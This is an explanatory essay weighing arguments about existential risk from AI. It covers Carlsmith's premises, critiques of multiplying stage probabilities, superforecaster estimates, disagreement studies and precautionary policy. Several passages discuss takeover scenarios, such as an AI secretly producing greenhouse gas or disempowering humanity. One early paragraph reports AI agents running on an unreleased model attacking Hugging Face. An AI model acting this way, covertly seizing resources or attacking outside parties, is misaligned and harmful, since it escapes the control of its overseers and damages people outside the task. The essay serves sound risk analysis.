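They criticise a 2025 study in which RAND tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone, but thought an AI might secretly make enough powerful greenhouse gas to do it. The critics ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't necessarily mean the risk is lower, because RAND could fix the inconsistency by taking either the greenhouse gas less seriously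 or the warheads more seriously.

Breakthrough Journal also finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. The well-known incidents happened in tests designed to push models to their limits. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns systems in use, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The attack still harmed an outside company, so the better response is to widen the premise to include testing.

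Carlsmith shares some of the sceptics' unease. He describes his scenario as "a very specific way things could go" and suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also points out that most people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) find little consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. They advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility, not proof or very high probability.

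### When multiplying makes a risk look too small

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low. Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises: people can build the systems (65 per cent), safe ones are much harder to build (35 per cent), and unsafe ones disempower humanity (20 per cent). Multiplied together, these again give about 5 per cent. Soares gives the premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which makes 77 per cent. Most of his hope comes from the possibility that dangerous systems will take longer to arrive than he expects.

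Soares believes that dividing the argument into stages helped to push Carlsmith's number down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with whom he wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Yudkowsky's account of how it happens:

1. People don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they assume that the earlier ones have happened.
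2. They forget that the same outcome could come about in other ways.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

An invented election illustrates the first mistake. A candidate has to clear six hurdles, and the average candidate has a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a 1.6 per cent chance of clearing them all. But suppose half the candidates are strong and clear each hurdle 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are weak and clear each one 10 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen candidate then has a 27 per cent chance of clearing all six. Clearing the first hurdle is evidence of strength, so the estimated chance of clearing the second should rise from 50 to 82 per cent.

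Carlsmith's later premises may be linked in a similar way. If AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings, companies and governments are probably bad at correcting such systems, which makes a permanent loss of control more likely. Carlsmith tried to allow for such links by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, but it is hard to tell whether he allowed enough.

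Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He also sees little connection between how hard AI is to align and how soon it arrives. His three-premise version is some evidence that the number of stages didn't determine his answer, although he admits he had got used to thinking in six stages.

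Harms was criticising a five-stage estimate of 2.6 per cent by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who adds that people also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply probabilities. Harms shows that splitting a risk into stages can also exaggerate it. Someone who guesses that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years implies a 63 per cent chance of disaster over the century, perhaps without evidence about any of those years.

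Counting other routes to disaster besides misalignment raises the estimate. Bentham's Bulldog adds 8 per cent for misuse of AI, which makes his total roughly four times his estimate for misalignment alone, and Harms would also count gradual disempowerment and dangers nobody has thought of. Carlsmith adds only a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, because he thinks nearly every such scenario requires the same basic steps.

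Sceptics are right to multiply the probabilities of the steps if the steps have separate causes and the disaster needs all of them. As their critics point out, multiplying can mislead if one cause lies behind several steps or the disaster could happen another way. Carlsmith's argument includes both separate and linked steps. The arrival of powerful systems may have little to do with how hard they are to make safe, but serious damage and the failure to contain it probably share a cause.

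### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecasting company Good Judgment used funding from Carlsmith's employer to have 21 of them assess his argument. They first answered alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith gives the median answers after a final round in May 2023.

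| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people will be able and tempted to build dangerous systems. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42 per cent, compared with his 21 per cent. But they thought it about fifty times less likely that such systems would then cause an existential catastrophe. Their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to about 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent.

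Much of this gap concerns whether people would correct the problem after early damage. The superforecasters gave permanent disempowerment only a 5 per cent chance even if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. That figure would be reasonable if such damage provoked a strong response, as the much smaller Flash Crash did, but it looks too low if the damage happened because people had already ignored several warnings.

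Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2 per cent, lower than the 1 per cent in the table. The median answers to different questions can come from different people, so their product may not match any one forecaster's estimate.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. In the same project, the superforecasters gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The 6 per cent estimate doesn't contradict their 1 per cent, because the question allows 130 more years and leaves out most of Carlsmith's conditions. But somebody could accurately quote either figure as the superforecasters' estimate and leave readers with very different impressions.

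### Why discussion changes few minds

Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters' because their written arguments didn't persuade him, he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also suspects that both sides know much the same considerations and differ mainly in how much weight they give them, which is hard to argue about.

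Other projects had similar results. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, some subject experts still disagreed strongly with superforecasters about extinction after debating it. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's account, objected that their group had barely argued. In another project, small groups of opposing experts worked together for months and still changed their views very little, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation there. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) cite this second project in *Why They Disagree* as a comparison for their own study.

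Researchers used AI models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The models paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, found about 7,500 pairs in which the two conclusions contradicted each other, and looked for the premises where the reasoning first diverged. On average, 40.1 per cent of these basic disagreements were about what causes what, 25.7 per cent were about what will happen, 19 per cent were about current facts, and 11.1 per cent were about values.

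The main causal disagreement is over whether AI is a designed product that its makers can control or something whose abilities and faults emerge in ways nobody foresees. Pessimists most often described a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people. Optimists replied that there is no credible path to such a system soon, or that a designed machine would lack the drives that animals evolved.

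Like Carlsmith and the superforecasters, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree largely about whether people could recover from mistakes. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure would allow no second chance.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and AI models had to infer many of the speakers' unstated premises. Still, the results suggest that months of conversation achieve so little because talking cannot test a causal claim, as an experiment can, or show whether a forecast was right, as waiting can.

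### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *Artificial intelligence there are problems we need to address right now*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and Hiemstra ask readers to concentrate on existing problems, such as AI's electricity use and the growing power of large technology companies, and not to be distracted by "the ghost of sentient AI". Breakthrough Journal argues that fear of misaligned machines has taken time and attention away from the ways people might misuse AI.

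Both complaints assume that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. This is plausible for research grants and parliamentary time, which are limited. It is less obvious for public concern, since news of one danger could also make people more alert to others. Researchers could test this by checking whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about fraud or discrimination. If it did, that would be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it would not be evidence that the risk is small.

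The two sets of concerns also overlap. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux says that AI, like climate change, could be a slow-moving catastrophe, one that weakens institutions and people's ability to direct their own lives. He thinks this could happen through the worsening of existing harms, without superintelligence. Reducing present harms may therefore be one way to reduce the long-term danger from the momentum route. His colleague Jonathan Welburn fears an extreme concentration of wealth and power, which he expects to be temporary but which could do harm for generations.

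The distraction argument is strongest against the idea that a danger deserves attention only if it could cause extinction. As Breakthrough Journal points out, a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived.

### Do the warnings sell products?

A more cynical objection is that companies warn about their systems to make them seem powerful. Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) says AI entrepreneurs very probably care more about raising their companies' valuations before a stock market listing than about humanity's wellbeing. It adds that denying the risk altogether would be dishonest.

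Companies gain when investors think AI will transform the world. But Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* repeats MIT Technology Review's point that telling customers a product might cause a catastrophe is an odd way to sell it. Breakthrough Journal mentions a different suspicion, that industry leaders call for a slower pace because they want to spend less on a race none of them can win. Since companies could have commercial motives both for exaggerating the danger and for slowing down, motives alone are a poor guide to whether the warnings are true.

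Some of the people warning about the risk have no product to sell. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He was very worried about extinction, though he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

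Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed to advise fellow mathematician Tsimerman's new research institute. Gowers isn't an expert on AI and says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He had long been more anxious about climate change, but came to think that his objections to AI risk were the first ones that occur to everybody and had well-known replies.

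These cases show that the fear is not just marketing. They are weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because people outside the companies often read the same books and papers as people inside them. Sincere people can also misjudge an unfamiliar danger. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told them that an escaped virus worried him far more than an escaped AI.

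### Acting before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report says governments face a dilemma, because acting early on weak evidence may be wasteful but waiting for proof may be harmful. Refusing to make a forecast doesn't avoid the problem since, as Carlsmith observes, people who can influence the future are often betting on it through their actions, whether or not they state any odds.

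Gowers makes the simplest case for acting: if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. It is hard to know whether their work would achieve this. They would have to remove a fiftieth of the risk on Carlsmith's original estimate, but half of it if the risk were only 0.2 per cent. People who think the risk is small should therefore ask for better evidence that a proposed measure would work.

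The value of waiting depends on whether a clear warning would arrive in time. Suppose a government can take a precaution now at a cost of 1, or wait and take it only if evidence shows that the danger is real. If the danger is real, the precaution prevents a disaster that would cost 1,000. The table gives the expected cost of waiting, with illustrative numbers.

| Chance that the danger is real | Warning comes too late 5% of the time | Warning comes too late 20% of the time |
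|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 10.0 |

Acting now is better wherever the figure is above 1. At a 1 per cent risk, the right choice depends on how often warnings come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous behaviour to become obvious while it is still fairly harmless, which would favour waiting. Soares doesn't expect a trillion-dollar accident to serve as a warning, because he thinks systems will go too quickly from being unable to cause one to being able to kill everyone.

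The cost of the precaution matters just as much. A precaution that cost 0.1 would be worth taking immediately in all six cases, though only just in the first. A precaution that cost 10 would be worth taking immediately only in the last case, and only just. People who disagree widely about the risk can therefore agree on cheap measures, such as many that build resilience, while disagreeing about a long halt to AI development. Real precautions may also fail or be aimed at the wrong danger, which strengthens the case for measures that a government can easily change or drop.

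Some measures also make it safer to wait for more evidence. Incident-reporting rules and outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could reveal a problem while people still have time to correct it. If these measures reduced the chance of a late warning from 20 to 5 per cent, the expected loss from waiting at a 1 per cent risk would fall from 2.0 to 0.5. In this example, the earlier warning would be worth up to 1.5, even if the danger later turned out not to be real.
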